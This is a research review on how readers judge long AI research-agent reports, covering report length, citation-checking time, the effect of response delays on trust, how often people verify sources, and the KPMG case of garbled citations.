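As a report gets longer, a careful reader should become less confident that it is free of errors, but no less confident in each claim. If 5 percent of claims are wrong, a reader of a hundred-claim report should be 95 percent confident in a typical claim and almost certain that the report contains a mistake. A questionnaire that asks only how much readers trust "the report" could be measuring either belief, so studies of long reports need to ask about both.

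### The time needed to check every citation

The officer could find the errors by checking every citation. In *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026), people took about 31 seconds to verify each claim in AI summaries of several news articles when the citation pointed to a passage. Claims in a research report probably take longer to check, because a link often opens a long page and the reader has to find the passage. A higher estimate comes from *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), in which 22 people used a set of tools to fact-check articles based on data. On average, they reached 6 verdicts in 24 minutes, or about 4 minutes each, including the time they spent reading and choosing claims.

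The table applies these times to typical reports from two agents. Word counts come from *ResearchRubrics*, and link counts come from the tests by Rao and colleagues. The table assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gives as an average for college students.

| Agent | Words | Time to read | Links | Time to check at 31 seconds each | Time to check at 4 minutes each |
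|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,500 | 30 minutes | 113 | 58 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| ChatGPT | 6,300 | 25 minutes | 41 | 21 minutes | 2.7 hours |

These figures are rough, because the word and link counts come from different questions and the agents have changed since 2025. But even at the faster speed, checking the Gemini report takes about twice as long as reading it. At the slower speed, checking takes a working day, which may be longer than the officer would have needed to research the question herself.

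Spot checks take less work but are much less reliable. If 5 of 100 citations would reveal a false claim and the officer opens 10 at random, she has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of them. She would have to open 45 to raise that chance to 95 percent. A clean spot check of ten is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the report is sound.

People who use these systems to save time have a reason not to check the output. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people rated how much they trusted an AI literature-review system's summaries and reports without human checking. The average was 3.02 out of 5, and people who expected to save more time tended to give higher ratings. The correlation was modest (0.30), and either could cause the other, since someone who trusts the output also expects to spend less time on it.

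### How people read full reports

Few studies have looked at how people judge full research reports, and those that have mostly asked which report was better, not whether readers believed it. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) collected votes from 17 students and researchers on reports answering 176 questions, but it didn't analyze length, and agreement between voters was low. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instructed annotators that longer reports are not automatically better and required them to read both reports in full. These rules are sensible for collecting training data, but they suppress reactions to length that an ordinary reader might have. Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to spend an hour with each of several tools, and reported that the longer reports from OpenAI's and Google's agents sometimes contained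 more useful information on exploratory questions.

The best evidence that people don't simply prefer longer answers comes from a 2026 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency. Agents searched a fixed collection of documents and wrote cited reports of up to 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents entered in the evaluation, which human assessors compared side by side. On the first 17 topics, reports averaged 805 words from the agent built on the open model GLM-5 and 951 words from the one built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Assessors favored the GLM-5 agent on 13 of the 17 topics, even though its reports covered fewer of the points graders were looking for.

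Length may not explain why the assessors preferred the GLM-5 reports. The difference in length had no detectable relation to how strongly they preferred one report, and the GLM-5 reports were also easier to read, with 22 words per sentence against 35. On another 25 topics, assessors preferred the GPT-5.6 agent's reports, though the gap could be due to chance. The assessors in that round had first listed facts that a good report should contain. People may reward completeness only when they know what could be missing, but the comparison can't show this because the topics also changed.

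Many people don't read the whole report. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from a tool that answers scientific questions with cited reports in several sections. Users skipped the introduction 43 percent of the time, and in 52 percent of reports they opened sections out of order. The tool's design encourages this because each section starts out collapsed under a one-sentence summary. The median session lasted 8 minutes, and users typically spent about 2 of those waiting for a report. In the remaining 6 minutes, a person could read roughly 1,500 words, or a fifth of a typical Gemini report, though half of the users came back to earlier reports and may have read more then.

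Researchers who delegate longer jobs to agents describe a similar problem. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents for research. All 12 said the volume of output, which included code and figures as well as reports, often or always overwhelmed them.

Readers who skim a report see fewer of its false claims. If a report contains 5 false claims spread evenly and the officer reads a fifth of it, she will see one of them on average. But she may take the whole report's length as a sign of thorough work and so trust the part she reads more than she would trust the same text on its own. The Steyvers experiment makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it on research reports.

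### Caveats, evidence and opposing views

Longer reports can also be more accurate, because qualifications add words. The Eastmere sentence would be right if it read "Bus trips rose 12 percent in the first year after the city abolished fares, and by the second year they were 31 percent above the 2022 level." This version is longer than the false one, and a strict word limit might have cut the part that makes it true. A report that explains how the council counted trips, or mentions a city where ridership didn't rise, also gives the officer good reasons to adjust her trust.

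Readers do respond to such signals in short answers. In the Steyvers experiment, the long "not sure" explanations often included reasons for doubt, and people were less confident in answers that expressed uncertainty. To estimate what would happen if every explanation matched the model's own level of confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two agreed. Readers' AUC rose from about 0.60 with ordinary explanations to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to produce the best results on the same data. Participants also gave their own answers to the exam questions, and they didn't get more of them right, because they could tell when the model was probably wrong but didn't know the correct answer.

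A longer answer needn't mislead users if the extra words distinguish strong claims from weak ones. But more explanation can increase reliance on its own, as one ChatGPT user reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Long reports may also leave out opposing views. In the DeepTRACE audit, more than half of the research agents' answers to debate questions were one-sided.

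Caveats also help less when people read only part of a report. If the agent puts the 31 percent figure in the Eastmere section and explains the two-year period in a closing section on data, an officer who reads only the Eastmere section will see the claim without its correction.

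## Does waiting for an answer change how people judge it?

In one laboratory experiment, people found a chatbot's answers slightly more thoughtful when the first word took 9 or 20 seconds to appear instead of 2, but their trust in the answers didn't detectably increase. In other studies a delay helped, hurt or made no difference, depending partly on whether people could see any work going on. Nearly all the waits lasted under two minutes, so the results are only a rough guide to research reports that take many minutes or hours.

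### Two, nine or twenty seconds

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 American adults completed three tasks with help from GPT-4o. About half got creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the rest got advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. The researchers' program held back each answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then displayed it at the same steady pace for everyone. The same model wrote all the answers, so the slower ones involved no extra work.

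Afterwards, participants rated the answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness was higher in the 9-second group (6.44) than in the 2-second group (6.19). Agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" didn't differ significantly between the groups. The delay had no detectable effect on the other four ratings or on how many questions people asked. Its effects didn't depend on the type of task.

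The result for thoughtfulness is fairly solid, but the one for usefulness is weak. With seven ratings tested, one may differ by chance. A strict correction multiplies each p-value by seven, which gives 0.007 × 7 = 0.049 for thoughtfulness and 0.028 × 7 = 0.196 for usefulness. Only thoughtfulness stays below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The result for trust doesn't rule out a small effect, because about 80 participants experienced each delay, too few to detect a change like the 0.09 points that links added in Li and Aral's much larger experiment.

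Tan and colleagues also excluded 69 of the 309 people with usable records, 63 because their typical wait was more than 20 percent longer than planned and 6 for other reasons. The limit was 2.4 seconds for the fast group and 24 seconds for the slow group. A busy server can easily add half a second but rarely adds four, so the exclusions may have fallen mostly on the fast group. If so, the people left in that group could differ from the others in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

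The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. About 45 percent reported little or no effect, and 31 percent thought the AI had been thinking or processing. Another 14 percent suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection, and 7 percent described frustration or anxiety. People most often suspected a technical problem after 20-second waits and in advice tasks. The question mentioned thoughtfulness and trustworthiness as examples of what a delay might affect, so it may have prompted some of these explanations.

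### Effort or malfunction

Those comments contain two opposite readings of a delay: the system is working hard, or something has gone wrong.

The first reading relies on the effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. In a 2004 experiment by Kruger and colleagues, people rated a painting more highly when told that the artist had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4.

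Machines don't always get the same credit. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies in which people judged predictions about things like student success, sales or football matches. Each prediction came with a description of how long it had taken. In one study, 486 people rated the accuracy of sales forecasts from 1 to 7:

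| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants thought a slow forecast had taken more effort, whether it came from a colleague or an algorithm. They tended to rate the colleague's forecast as more accurate when they thought it had taken more effort, but perceived effort was unrelated to their accuracy ratings for the algorithm. Efendić and colleagues attribute this difference to how hard the task seems for each. Eighty-one percent of participants thought forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and 79 percent thought it was easy for an algorithm.

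This explains why slowness didn't improve people's judgments of the algorithm, but not why it made them worse. Suspicion of a malfunction would explain that, since a program that takes a long time on an easy task may be faulty. Efendić and colleagues suggest this as a question for future research but didn't test it, so the evidence for it is mostly comments like those from Tan's participants.

People also relied less on slower predictions. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each labeled as taking roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three predictions that would earn them a small bonus if correct. Fast predictions made up 63.5 percent of their choices, compared with about half if speed hadn't mattered. The preference was stronger among Americans (67.6 percent) than among Britons (59.3 percent), who knew the English league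 better. The transport officer might also give speed more weight when a report covers a subject she doesn't know.

The apparent difficulty of the task could also explain why Tan's participants reacted differently. When Efendić and colleagues told people that a prediction was very difficult, people judged slower predictions to be more accurate. But the researchers showed this only for human and algorithmic predictions combined. If it holds for algorithms alone, a long wait should count in a research agent's favor, because reading dozens of pages probably seems hard even for a machine. Another limitation is that participants in these studies read about the delays instead of experiencing them.

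### Showing the work

What people see during a delay can affect how they interpret it. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested this with simulated travel websites. While people waited for flight results, some saw only a progress bar, and others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched. In the first experiment, the list raised the average rating of the service's value from 4.96 to 5.36 out of 7. People tended to value the service less the longer they waited, with or without the list.

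In the second experiment, 118 people tried two travel sites that returned the same flights, one instantly and the other after a wait. The table shows how many preferred the slower site.

| Wait | Progress bar only | Progress bar and list of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 42% | 62% |
| 60 seconds | 23% | 63% |

Everyone could already see from the progress bar that the site was still running, and in a later experiment people with and without the list felt equally uncertain while they waited. So the list probably didn't work by easing fears of a malfunction. People who saw the list thought the site had made more effort, and they felt more grateful to the company, which supports the effort account. But people can value a service more out of gratitude without finding its results more believable.

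Participants' ratings depended less on how much work the site did than on whether they saw it. Buell and Norton had the site search either 3 or 36 sources and found no significant effect on perceived value, though with only 116 participants they could have missed a moderate effect. Showing the list of sources raised the rating by 0.69 points when the site searched 36 sources and by 0.21 points when it searched 3.

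The list can also lower people's ratings. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an unattractive match rated the service 2.47, compared with 3.23 for those who saw only a progress bar. They could see at once that the match was poor. The Eastmere sentence looks fine, so a reader who had watched the agent work would have no such reason to judge it more harshly.

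Most chatbots show the text as the model writes it, so the answer itself can serve as the display. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site reused stored answers to some repeated questions, chosen at random. Stored answers typically appeared within 0.3 seconds, while new ones took 4.3 seconds. Reusing an answer lowered its chance of winning a vote by about 26 percentage points, excluding ties. Among 265 texts that received votes both ways, the same text won on average 57 percent of its votes when visitors watched it unfold and 29 percent when it appeared at once.

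Stored answers, which appeared instantly, got fewer thumbs-up partly because the answer beside them was usually still appearing. But they also got fewer when both answers were stored. Visitors may have thought an instant answer took less work, or they may have found text easier to follow when it arrived gradually. Chen and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

In *While We Wait*, Lee, Yadav and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who had used AI image generators. The participants accepted the waits, and sometimes valued them as part of the creative process, but rarely noticed the progress indicators. Interviews with so few people can't show whether waiting raised their opinion of the images. A written message may have more effect than a progress bar. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a notice such as "Analyzing your request..."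 increased trust during a pause.

### Slow answers in everyday use

Chen and colleagues also tested whether answers that appeared more slowly than usual won more votes. They used days when a model's provider was busy, because congestion slows an answer without making the question harder. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers didn't win more votes. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

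Tan and colleagues delayed the first word of the answer, while Chen and colleagues measured the time until the last word, so their findings don't contradict each other. The French website also shows neither answer until both models have started, so a late first word from one model delays both answers, and visitors can't credit or blame either model for the delay.

Waiting did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. Each doubling of the wait lowered the share who asked one by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23 percent. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. A follow-up question is one way to uncover a mistake in a long report, but the officer may not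 ask "over what period?" if the answer would take another ten minutes. This is a guess, because the waits in these studies were much shorter and none of the conversations involved a research agent.

### When a report takes minutes

The longest wait in Tan's experiment was 20 seconds, so we can't simply extrapolate its ratings to a ten-minute wait. Ratings of thoughtfulness had already stopped rising between 9 and 20 seconds. Buell and Norton suggest that people's tolerance depends on how long they expect a service to take. Someone who chooses a deep research mode expects to wait, so she may find ten minutes normal and a report that arrives in 20 seconds careless.

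People may also leave while the agent works. If the officer starts a report before a meeting and returns an hour later, she hasn't felt interrupted by the delay or watched the agent work. She finds the whole report at once, much like a stored answer on the French website, but she knows it took time to produce. The experiments don't show which of these facts would matter more to her. Tan and colleagues suggest that for tasks lasting minutes or hours, the length of the delay may matter less than how the system presents it and fits it into other work.

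For the longest tasks, UX Tigers, a website about interface design, recommends showing users the agent's progress, letting them correct it partway through and reminding them of their original request. It doesn't provide evidence about how these features affect trust.

The list on Buell and Norton's simulated travel site gave people no information about whether the flights were good. A research agent's display can be more informative because it can list the searches the agent ran and the pages it opened. If it shows that some documents wouldn't open, the reader learns about a gap that the finished report may not mention.

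But the same display could mislead her about Eastmere. It would accurately show the agent opening the council's annual transport report, which is the right source. It wouldn't show that the agent's notes had dropped the two-year period. If people respond more to seeing work done than to its amount or quality, as they did on the travel site, she might trust the 31 percent figure more because she had watched the agent find it. Tan and colleagues deliberately left progress messages and visible reasoning out of their experiment and name both as subjects for future research.

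### Slower answers and better answers

None of this shows that people judge accuracy better when they wait. Tan's tasks had no right answers to score, and the flights on the travel site were identical by design. On the French website, voters called the same text incorrect about 7 percentage points more often when it appeared at once. Its wording hadn't changed, so in nearly all cases its accuracy hadn't either. (The penalty for stored answers remained when Chen and colleagues left out questions whose answers go out of date.)

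Delay can still be a useful clue to an answer's quality when it comes from extra work. A model that spends more computation on reasoning, or an agent that reopens its sources to check a draft, can produce a better answer. But extra work doesn't always help. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, citations supported their claims less often when agents could make more tool calls. Delay can also come from a busy server, which doesn't improve the answer.

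Suppose 80 percent of an agent's claims are true in an ordinary run and 90 percent are true when it checks its draft. Checking makes a run slow, but so does a busy server, and each accounts for half of the slow runs. A reader who knows only that a run was slow should be 85 percent confident in a typical claim:

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85

She would be 5 points too confident when the server was busy and 5 points too doubtful when the agent had checked its draft. She could correct both mistakes if the system told her the reason for the delay, which she can't work out from the waiting time alone. Companies don't always give users this kind of information. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* notes that users increasingly have to choose between faster and slower models without guidance on what the choice means for them.

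Developers can also delay answers on purpose. Some may have good reasons, such as giving people time to think before an important decision. Park, Barber and colleagues applied this idea to choices like granting parole in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019). But Tan told Washington Square News (2026), a student newspaper at New York University, that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Users can't easily find out how long the computation took, so Tan and colleagues recommend that developers who deliberately slow answers explain this to users or let them control the pace.

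## How often do people check the sources?

People rarely check the sources of short AI answers. In the clearest count, they looked at the citations in about one answer in ten, and looking meant only reading a web address. Yet in a survey of 1,000 American AI users, almost everyone said they verify answers some of the time. Both could be true, since even someone who checks one answer in fifty verifies answers "some of the time". Neither result covers long research reports. The closest evidence comes from 15 researchers who used AI tools to explore the scientific literature.

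### Hovering over a citation

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people rated three-sentence answers while the website recorded when they moved the pointer over a citation. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8 percent. Hovering revealed only the page's address, so counting it as checking is generous. The transport officer would see an address on the council's own site and have no reason to doubt the Eastmere sentence.

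Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42 percent) checked them at least once, and those 83 checked them for an average of 2.3 answers out of ten. If everyone had been equally likely to check, about 64 percent would have checked at least once, so checking seems to be partly a personal habit. Men, liberals and city dwellers checked more. People didn't check less often as they went through the ten questions, and they didn't check significantly more for any type of question.

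People who saw five citations per answer were more likely to check at least once than people who saw one (58 percent against 25). But with five numerals, the pointer is also more likely to land on one by accident. If people had an independent 25 percent chance of hovering over each citation, 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76 percent would have hovered over at least one. The real figure is lower, so each citation probably got less attention when there were five. If this continues as the number grows, most of the links in a research report will go unread, though nobody has tested this with dozens of links.

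People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. It would be easy to conclude that checking lowers trust, but the same pattern can appear when checking changes nobody's mind. Suppose readers rate 80 answers at 8 out of 10 and 20 answers at 5, and then check 4 of the first group and 6 of the second because they are more curious about answers they doubt:

average for checked answers = (4 × 8 + 6 × 5) ÷ 10 = 6.2

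average for unchecked answers = (76 × 8 + 14 × 5) ÷ 90 = 7.5

The checked answers score 1.3 points lower, although no rating changed. A third factor, such as subject knowledge, could also produce this pattern, because people who know a subject well may be both harder to impress and more interested in the sources.

A bad citation may discourage further checking. People with random citations hovered over them less than people with valid ones did, though the two kinds looked identical until someone hovered. Perhaps seeing one irrelevant address was enough to make some people stop checking. The difference could also come from who happened to be in each group, as could the gap in their trust ratings.

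### Clicks and reading time

Li and Aral recorded how long people stayed on each page of their experiment and how many times they clicked. People who gave an answer a trust score of 5 out of 7 typically spent about 51 seconds on the page and clicked 8.5 times. Most of those clicks must have been on the questionnaire, which asked for six ratings per answer.

Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.107 more clicks and 1.1 fewer seconds. Li and Aral suggest that people who trust AI answers click on them sooner and evaluate them less critically. The data give this little support, because trust explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in either measure, and more than 80 percent of the ratings came from groups whose answers had no source links to click. The result mostly concerns clicks unrelated to sources, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people hovered more over citations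 in answers they trusted less.

Comparing the groups is more useful, because Li and Aral assigned people to them at random. The table shows how each group differed from people who read the plain AI answers without links.

| What the group saw | Source links | Clicks per page | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers with links | Yes | +0.33 | +5.9 |
| The same text, labeled as not written by AI | No | −0.57 | −2.5 |
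| An explanation of how AI search works | No | −0.44 | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Highlighting for certainty | No | −0.41 | −5.1 |
| Share of users who found it helpful | No | −0.43 | −1.7 (not significant) |

Links raised both clicks and time, so they encouraged some people to look further. Compared with the plain AI group, people with links made about one extra click for every three answers. But the plain AI group clicked unusually often for a group without links. Compared with the other four groups without links, the increase was 0.7 to 0.9 clicks per answer. Even if every extra click went to a link, people left most links unopened, because many answers had several.

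Six extra seconds is also very little time for checking. At the 31 seconds per claim in Guan's study, people could verify only about one claim for every five answers, and they presumably spent some of that time reading the names of the sources.

People with links spent longer than the other groups on the first three answers, but the gap then shrank. Li and Aral found no sign that people noticed an invalid link even in the first answer, when they were paying the most attention. People who saw one there trusted that answer about as much as everyone else did (a difference of 0.03 points), and their trust across all nine answers was no lower. If attention fades in the same way over a research report, the officer will check the opening pages most carefully, wherever the errors are.

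Both experiments used paid participants, who had no particular need for the answers. People may check sources more when they have a decision to make, or less when nobody has asked them to rate anything. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run such experiments on real users, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results.

### What people say they do

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025, all of whom used an AI system at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verify its answers, and 14 said they always do. The other 947 fall somewhere in between, so the survey gives a good idea of how many people ever check but a poor one of how many answers they check.

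The most common method was to look up more information online. People also commonly reviewed the sources the AI provided and looked at what others had said online. Few compared several chatbots or asked the AI how confident it was. Counts of hovers and clicks miss some checking because they don't include separate searches. If the officer searches for "Eastmere bus ridership" in another tab, she may find the council's yearly figures without hovering over or clicking the report's link.

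When asked why they double-check, 58.5 percent wanted to be sure of the facts for their own use, and 52.2 percent wanted to be sure before passing them on. About 40 percent were testing how accurate the AI was, and 39 percent did it when the subject was important. Respondents also rated how far they agreed with five statements:

| Statement | Average agreement (1–5) |
|---|---|
| I often double-check AI responses for accuracy | 3.41 |
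| I don't fact-check them unless the information seems obviously false | 3.12 |
| I assume they are accurate unless proven otherwise | 3.10 |
| Fact-checking them takes too much time | 2.92 |
| I'm uncertain about how to verify them | 2.70 |

The first two statements describe opposing habits, but the average for each is slightly above the middle of the scale. Some people may do one and some the other, or the same people may think of themselves as careful while checking only what looks wrong. Respondents may also have overstated how much they check, as people often do with habits they approve of. Most had reason to be careful, since 81 percent recalled getting at least some false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month.

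Checking only what seems obviously false saves a lot of time, but it would miss the Eastmere error, because a 31 percent rise after a city abolishes fares is quite believable.

### Researchers who kept checking

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes people who behaved very differently. Fifteen researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, said what they were thinking as they explored a topic with AI. They used a tool of their own choice, then Research Rabbit, which maps connections between papers, and Elicit, which summarizes groups of papers. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

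Eleven of the 15 users had to keep re-establishing their trust by verifying repeatedly, rather than building it up as they used the tools. Eight checked authors' names, publication years and citations by hand, often rechecking the same details. One read each paper's abstract first to make sure the tool hadn't invented something or taken it out of context.

Citations could be irrelevant as well as fabricated. One participant knew the field well enough to say of one citation, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." All 15 participants also used shortcuts, such as recognizing an author whose earlier work they respected, or checking where a paper had appeared and how often others had cited it. These shortcuts help a reader decide whether a paper is worth reading, but not whether it supports the AI's sentence.

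These researchers probably checked more than most people would. They had professional reputations to protect, most had learned to do research before AI tools were common, and someone was watching them work. Gautam and colleagues also counted how many participants behaved in a certain way, not how many citations they verified, so we can't compare their rate with the one in ten from the hovering experiment. Still, the tools the participants used are closer to web-research agents than a three-sentence chatbot answer is. The study shows that people with the right training can keep checking such tools, but that checking takes up some of the time the tools were supposed to save. Ten of the 15 participants dealt with this by using AI only for low-stakes tasks.

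### The KPMG report

Trained professionals don't always check their sources. In October 2025 the consulting and accounting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve their customers. Its 45 citations were all attached to examples from particular countries. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and checking citations, reviewed them. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only 5 were accurate, 28 seemed to refer to a real source but got the title or other details wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace.

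GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the report's claims. Combining its two lists gives this result:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled but traceable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The accurate citations supported their claims no better than the garbled ones, though five is a very small sample and one of the five failed because its footnote was misplaced. The audits of research agents also found that a reader who confirms only that a source exists learns little about the claim.

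Some of the errors were easy to see. The report said a Japanese railway company was using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the endnote cited a press release dated 2019, years before such agents were on the market. In another source, the "agents" were human customer-service staff. The report nevertheless stayed online for more than seven months, and trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered it.

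Transport for London, the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that the report misdescribed how they use AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others*. So the evidence that the claims were wrong doesn't come only from GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in finding bad citations. The UBS example had one of the five accurate citations. KPMG removed the report, began an investigation and said it expects staff to validate content and verify sources.

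How the errors arose is less certain. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, that the tool exaggerated what it found to fit the request, and that nobody at KPMG checked the result. It argues that a person might get a few titles wrong but would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly all of them or put a topic where the author should be. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the finished text. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The case is therefore good evidence that bad citations can get through a large firm's publishing process, but weaker evidence about web-research agents.

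Two more of the four largest accounting firms had similar problems. EY had withdrawn a report on loyalty programs shortly before the KPMG case, and TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described the problems at PwC in August 2026. These cases became known because someone went looking for them, so we can't use them to estimate what share of professional reports have the same fault.

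### Why so few people check

In its investigation of the EY report, GPTZero blamed the "friction of creating and checking citations". As a rough estimate of the friction in checking, if 5 percent of a report's claims are false and a check exposes 80 percent of the false ones, the officer will find on average one error for every 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 25 claims she checks. Finding one error would take her about 13 minutes at 31 seconds per claim, or 100 minutes at 4 minutes per claim, the slower of the two speeds estimated for long reports.

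Checking at the slower speed makes sense only if avoiding a typical undetected error is worth more than 100 minutes of her time. Avoiding a wrong figure in a budget memo might well be worth that much, but avoiding a wrong date in a background paragraph won't be. Leaving many claims unchecked is therefore sensible, so a low rate of checking doesn't by itself show that readers are careless.

She can't tell which claims are false. If something marked a group of claims, half of them false, she would find an error every two or three checks, or about every 10 minutes at the slower speed. Without such a mark, 24 of every 25 checks find no error. After a run of clean checks, she may reasonably conclude that she is wasting her time and stop before reaching the Eastmere sentence.

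A mistake can also hurt other people. If she puts the 31 percent figure in her memo and it's wrong, the council that plans its budget around it will lose more than she does. KPMG's report misdescribed organizations that had no part in writing it. Someone who considers only her own time and losses will check less than everyone affected would want.

Citations can discourage people from checking sources by suggesting that someone already has. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said links make it seem that the AI "actually went in and did research". Readers of a consulting report have even more reason to assume the sources were checked, because the firm's name is on the cover. An author can trust the tool, an editor can trust the author and a journalist can trust the firm, without any of them opening the source.

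A published report has many readers, and any one of them can expose an error, as GPTZero did with KPMG's report. A web-research agent usually writes for a single user, so if the officer doesn't open the council's report, probably nobody will before the figure goes into her memo.

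## Do citations keep readers from believing confidently wrong claims?

Citations can stop some readers from accepting a wrong answer, but the best experiment found only a modest effect. When an AI system gave a wrong answer with an explanation, 83 percent of people agreed with it if the answer had no sources, and 77 percent agreed if it had three links. The answers were at most a paragraph long, and the links led to real and mostly accurate pages. Nobody appears to have tested whether citations reduce false beliefs among readers of long research reports.

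### Three effects in one formula

Citations could reduce the number of false claims the transport officer sees, help her catch some of the rest, and make her more willing to believe the claims she doesn't check. A simple formula combines these three effects:

accepted false claims = n × e × b × (1 − c × d)

As before, n is the number of claims and e is the share that are false. b is the chance that the reader believes a false claim when she finds no error in it. She checks a share c of the claims, and each check of a false claim has a chance d of exposing the error.

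Take an invented report with 100 claims, 5 of them false. Without citations, she believes 60 percent of the false claims and has no links to check. With citations, b rises to 70 percent, she checks a tenth of the claims, and a check exposes an error 70 percent of the time:

without citations: 100 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 3.0

with citations: 100 × 0.05 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 3.3

The cited report leaves the reader with slightly more false beliefs than an uncited one, because citations make her trust every false claim more, while her checks expose only 7 percent of them. The difference would disappear if she checked about 20 percent of the claims. It would also disappear, without any extra checking, if having to cite sources lowered the agent's error rate by about 8 percent, from 5 false claims in 100 to 4.6.

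The result depends heavily on how much citations raise b, and ten points is probably too much for short answers. In experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues, citations raised trust by about 1.5 and 4 percent of the rating scale, respectively. If belief rose from 60 percent by the same number of points, the officer would break even by checking about 3.5 or 9 percent of the claims. People mostly read only a citation's web address, so they would rarely catch 70 percent of errors, even though they look at citations in about one short answer in ten, which seems often enough. Treating a trust rating as a probability of belief is also crude, and nobody has measured the rise for a long report.

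The formula omits several factors that could matter. Readers tend to check claims they already doubt, many of which they might have rejected anyway. They can also search the web without citations, so clicking a link may only replace a search. The formula also gives a wrong date in a background paragraph the same weight as a wrong figure in a budget.

Most importantly, it leaves out true claims. If belief in the 95 true claims also rose from 60 to 70 percent, the officer would believe, on average, 9.5 more true claims and about 0.25 more false ones. Citations could therefore leave her better informed overall without protecting her from confidently wrong claims.

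### Does having to cite make an agent more accurate?

An ideal test would run the same research agent with and without a citation requirement and count the false claims in its reports. The available studies each measure something related instead, and their results conflict.

The oldest of these studies, *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), found that citing made answers worse. The team asked seven language models questions about long documents, with and without an instruction to cite the supporting sentences, then removed the citation marks and had GPT-4o score the answers. All seven models scored lower on average when they had to cite. GPT-4o dropped from 78.2 to 69.4 out of 100, but Claude 3 Sonnet only from 78.3 to 77.6. The scores also reward completeness, so the models may have left more out without making more false claims. The team attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.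 Two small models that it trained on cited answers scored 4 to 5 points higher with citations than without, so citing doesn't always make answers worse. Today's research agents have presumably had much more training in citing than the models of 2024.

Hirsch and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions for the orchestrator of Nvidia AI-Q, a research agent, telling it not to use information without citations. Over 50 questions, the share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent, and the score for report quality stayed the same. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so luck may explain part of the gain. At face value, unsupported claims fell by 14 percent, from 35.5 to 30.4 per 100 claims. If false claims fell at the same rate, the drop would exceed the 8 percent the officer needs.

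They probably didn't. Citation mistakes fell from 70 to 60 percent of the orchestrator's errors, so hallucinations rose from about 30 to about 40 percent of them. The orchestrator's share of all errors also fell, from 84.7 to 77.0 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a rough number of orchestrator hallucinations per 100 claims:

before: 35.5 × 0.847 × 0.30 = 9.0

after: 30.4 × 0.770 × 0.40 = 9.4

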